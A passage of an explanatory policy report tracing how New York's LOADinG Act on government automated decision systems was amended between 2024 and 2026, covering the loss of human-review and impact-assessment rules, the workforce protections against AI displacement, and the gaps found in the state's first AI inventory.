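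These provisions could have restricted automation more than the human-review rule did. An agency could comply with that rule by training a supervisor, but supervision would not have allowed it to transfer employees' work to software. The provisions' effect would have depended largely on the meaning of "transfer", which the act did not define. A program that only flagged doubtful claims might have counted as help for caseworkers, or as a transfer of part of their job.

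## What the chapter amendments removed and kept

Each of the three later enactments changed both the 2024 act's safeguards for the public and its workforce protections.

### The first chapter amendment

Hochul signed the first chapter amendment on 14 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July, according to the privacy newsletter Byte Back. The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, had reported that she asked for technical changes in her message approving the 2024 act. The New York State Senate's *S. 822* (2025) went further, repealing the human-review rule, the impact assessments and the duty to tell the legislature about existing systems. It also repealed the act's short title, although people still call the law the LOADinG Act.

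The amendment added two disclosure requirements. State agencies must publish a yearly list of software that "materially" automates or replaces human decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. The Office of Information Technology Services, which runs the state's technology, must publish a yearly inventory of agencies' AI systems.

The inventory covers AI that could meaningfully influence decisions about people's safety, welfare or rights, including their eligibility for benefits. It excludes "basic automation" and software that follows preset rules. The 2024 act had covered such software, so a program that refuses benefits by applying a fixed list of conditions moved from the strictest rules to none. The office may also withhold information for computer security or under the exceptions in the state's public records law.

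The amendment moved the workforce protections into the Civil Service Law, which governs public employment, and narrowed them in two ways. The protections now applied only to AI systems as the inventory defines them, and they no longer barred agencies from transferring future duties to them. An agency could therefore give existing work to simple rule-based software, or use AI for a new program that no employee had worked on.

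Gonzalez's sponsor memorandum, as the Manhattan Institute summarizes it, said the changes would streamline the law and address concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. That complaint is plausible for some of the rules. The former tax officials who criticized the bill in 2024 had objected to its coverage of routine software and its thirty-day wait. But legislators could have exempted simple programs or shortened the wait. The memorandum's reason doesn't explain why they also removed every safeguard for high-stakes decisions.

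Gonzalez later blamed Hochul for watering down lawmakers' transparency provisions, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), an article on the news site New York Focus. This is the closest the public record comes to identifying who wanted the law weakened, but it reflects one side of the negotiation and concerns transparency rather than human review. The article also attributes the power to withhold inventory details to the version signed in late 2024, which had no inventory. The first chapter amendment added both the inventory and the power to withhold details from it.

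### The 2025 expansion

Hochul signed the expansion on 19 December 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 7599-C* (2025) restored impact assessments with largely the same contents and the same weaknesses. For example, agencies can still assess their own software.

The expansion applied to counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities and police districts as well as the state. It would have covered New York City's police and medical examiner, whose software the NYCLU had criticized. It also dropped the 2024 act's definition of a public assistance benefit, which had excluded federal programs run by the state. That would have made it easier to apply the rules to software for Medicaid or food assistance.

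The expansion restored human review less clearly. The 2024 act had banned high-stakes uses of automated systems without meaningful human review and required assessments of the systems it permitted. The expansion copied the act's definition of human review and its assessment clause, which still referred to tools "permitted under" an earlier section. But that section now only required agencies to publish a list of their tools, so it no longer permitted or banned any of them.

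The clause could mean that every tool needed human review, or that only tools with human review needed an assessment. Under the second reading, an agency could have avoided the assessment by removing the human reviewer. A court might well have rejected such a perverse result, but the wording made the argument possible.

These rules were due to start a year after signing. Two other parts took effect immediately: a second state inventory, covering automated tools of all kinds, and a one-time disclosure to the legislature, due within a year. The inventory's first deadline was unworkable because agencies had to submit their information before the bill was signed. The state had to publish the inventory on 30 December 2025, eleven days after Hochul signed the bill, and the agencies' information was due sixty days before publication.

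The expansion also applied the workforce protections to school districts and public universities, and once again to rule-based software. Parts of it were hastily drafted. Several clauses meant for school employees barred the transfer of duties performed by employees "of the state", a phrase apparently copied from the existing law.

### The second chapter amendment and current law

Hochul signed the second chapter amendment on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed the restored assessments and human-review provisions, the second inventory and the disclosure to the legislature. It corrected the wording on school employees, again limited the workforce protections to AI systems, and extended those protections to counties, cities, towns and villages. The sponsor memorandum, which the Manhattan Institute quotes, called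 the bill "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter", which doesn't explain why the change was made.

No later change to the act is known. As of December 2026, its main provisions are these:

| Provision | Who must comply | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly list of automated employment tools | State agencies | No expiry date |
| Yearly list of automated employment tools, "to the extent feasible" | Local governments, school districts and public universities | Unclear |
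| Public inventory of AI systems | State technology office, using information from state agencies | No expiry date |
| Bars on using AI to displace employees or take over their existing duties | State agencies, local governments, school districts and public universities | 1 July 2028 for state and most local employees; unclear for universities |

The expiry dates are unclear because the second chapter amendment set an end date for the 2025 expansion but not for its own provisions, which created the local lists and the current university protections. The Manhattan Institute reads the July 2028 date as covering the whole framework, which may be what the legislature intended.

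The restored rules could never bind an agency, because the second repeal took effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the expansion, and another clause removed the one-year delay. Even if the repeal had to wait for the rules' original start date, both would take effect together and agencies would have no duties under the rules. CounselStack, an online legal database, still displays the assessment section on its page *§ 503. Impact assessments*, with a note that it takes effect on 19 December 2026. A reader who relied on that page would wrongly expect the duties to begin this month.

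Some supporters have also made the law sound stronger than it is. In June 2025, four months after the first repeal, NYSUT's *LOADing Act 2* (2025), a memorandum supporting the expansion, presented the existing protections as a first step against letting AI become "the sole decision maker" for vital services. No rule in effect at the time required human review. The claim has some support because the bar on transferring existing duties stops an agency from handing a caseworker's current decisions to an AI system. But the bar does not prevent AI from making decisions that no employee makes now.

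### The dispute over job protection

The unions see the bar on transferring duties as protection for the public as well as for employees. NYSUT argued that human judgment should take precedence when public employees make decisions that could alter people's lives. Other unions put jobs first. *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025), from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), described the expansion as protection from layoffs, terminations and cuts in hours or pay before mentioning transparency. According to the Manhattan Institute, the union for City University staff said it had worked with NYSUT and lawmakers to draft the new language.

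The Empire Center had called the 2024 act "an early Christmas present" for public employee unions. It argued that the unions' concerns about safety and accuracy were largely a pretext, and quoted an officer of the Public Employees Federation who told lawmakers that workers needed protection from losing their jobs to AI. But a union's interest in protecting jobs does not show that its other concerns were insincere.

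The Empire Center's stronger argument was that a law like this one would have blocked past technological progress. The number of state employees in office and clerical roles fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023 as technology improved. Automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors, and the Empire Center says it also cut costs and improved air quality, safety and travel times.

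The current law would have blocked less past automation than the 2024 act would have. Word processors and simple databases, which took over much clerical work, would probably fall outside the current law's definition of AI. Automated tolling is harder to classify because cameras that read license plates may use computer vision, which the definition includes.

The Manhattan Institute makes a similar case against the current version, arguing that its bar on transferring existing duties prevents "almost any productivity improvements through the use of AI". An agency could not automate employees' work even after they retire. Key terms such as "displacement" remain undefined, so cautious managers may avoid AI altogether rather than risk a union complaint.

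The point about retirements is a good one, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the Manhattan Institute draws. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average. Those agents kept doing their jobs with help from software, and the law leaves some room for that kind of use. The Manhattan Institute itself accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside the definition. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute estimated that 84% of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions are highly automatable. This figure, the other main one the Manhattan Institute cites, is more relevant because the law would most clearly restrict fully automating such work.

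Nobody has yet shown that the act stopped a particular project. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under it, although it notes that many complaints stay private until they are decided. The institute's best example is a September 2025 complaint by the Civil Service Employees Association, alleging that the Nassau County district attorney had automated case-input work and reduced employees' overtime. The union relied on its contract and collective-bargaining law because the act did not cover counties at the time.

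The Manhattan Institute says the union could now also bring such a complaint under the act. The union might have trouble winning. The bar on cutting hours covers only non-overtime work, so the union would have to rely on the bar on transferring duties. It would also have to show that the software was AI that directly affected the public, not basic automation.

The critics are right that the law is unbalanced. Unions have a strong reason to enforce its job protections, but the act gives people affected by a faulty decision almost no protections they could enforce. The Manhattan Institute would address its own objection by loosening the workforce rules, which alone would not restore human review or assessments.

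### The refused benefits claim under current law

The act would now do very little for the claimant whose employer misspelled her name. If the labor department's program matches names and wages by fixed rules, it falls outside the AI inventory, and the act does not require the department to disclose it. The lists of employment tools would not help her because they cover decisions about jobs and pay, not claims for benefits.

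If the program uses machine learning, the department should report it for the inventory because it influences eligibility for a government benefit. Unless the state withheld the entry, she might then learn that the program exists and what it is for, but not that it had missed half her wages. The act does not entitle her to an explanation, an impact assessment or human review. She would still have the right to a hearing that other laws give unemployment claimants.

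The workforce protections exist for caseworkers, but they might also help her. If caseworkers already check wage records, the department cannot transfer that task to an AI system, so a person would still look at her claim. However, the protections don't require caseworkers to understand the software or correct its mistakes, and they don't apply if the department uses a simple rule-based program.

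### The comptroller's audit and the AI inventory

With the assessments gone, the public depends mainly on the inventory and the state's internal AI policy. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, New York's elected chief auditor, audited how well that policy was working and released the results on 3 April 2025. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reported that the audit covered the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. Agencies were already using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, and DiNapoli said that safeguards were not keeping pace.

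The audit found that the state had no working inventory more than a year after the policy began, according to the Manhattan Institute. It also found no process for checking whether agencies followed the policy's rules on human oversight. This matters for the claim that internal policy can replace the repealed law, because a rule that staff must make final decisions offers little assurance if nobody checks that they do. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* noted that the state's first chief AI officer was just starting work when the audit came out.

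The technology office updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings, Zou reported. That spring, DiNapoli continued to press for better oversight of government AI in an opinion article. Randall (2025) shared the article on a blog about public employment law, in *New York State Needs Better Oversight*. The auditors had also predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses of AI.

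That prediction was correct. The state published the first inventory on 30 December 2025. Zou found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported anything, listing 19 programs in total. The entries ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The technology office's director, Dru Rai, told legislators in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and guessed that agencies had withheld some programs for safety or privacy reasons.

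The inventory omitted several known systems. The motor vehicles department had used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010, but the inventory listed only its tools for checking documents and translating forms. Also missing were the chatbots that help with calls about benefits at at least seven county social services departments. The inventory did not include the State Police, although contract records show that the agency uses Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The state's homeland security department reported using the same service.

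Agencies may have lawfully withheld some of these systems or believed that the definition did not cover them. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether to report software that prioritizes applications or flags cases for investigation. The technology office does not independently check the entries, so outsiders cannot tell a lawful omission from a mistake. A spokesperson said the office had since given agencies more documentation and training. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

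Being listed does not mean that a program is safe. The labor department listed Eightfold, a job-matching service that faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening of applicants, and said it had completed a risk assessment. When Gonzalez asked Rai how his office was managing such risks, Rai said that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". In June 2026 his office removed a provision that would have required some agencies, including the labor department, to get its help with their risk assessments.

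### The NYCLU and the amendments

The NYCLU has made no known comment on any of the three later enactments. Its silence on the two chapter amendments is weak evidence of its views, because each amendment became law about five weeks after being introduced. The NYCLU had more time to comment on the expansion, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Hochul signed in December.

This comparison of the 2024 act and the current act with the NYCLU's standards is an inference, not the organization's stated position. The 2024 act met the NYCLU's standard for a comprehensive impact assessment and partly met five others. The current act partly meets one, public transparency. It does not require agencies to assess their software, tell people about it, let them contest its results or keep a human in control of final decisions. It also does not require privacy audits or ban discriminatory systems.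 The internal policy's risk assessments fill a little of this gap, but agencies conduct them largely on their own, and the NYCLU wants impartial assessments.

The inventory resembles the basic disclosure that the NYCLU sought from city agencies in 2020 and state agencies in 2023. Schwarz wanted the city bill to exclude routine tools, so a narrower definition is not a fault in itself. But the state's definition excludes rule-based programs even when they decide who receives benefits.

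The State Police do not appear in the first inventory. This fits Schwarz's earlier warning about disclosure exceptions in policing, but neither the State Police nor the technology office would tell Zou whether the police had submitted any programs for review.
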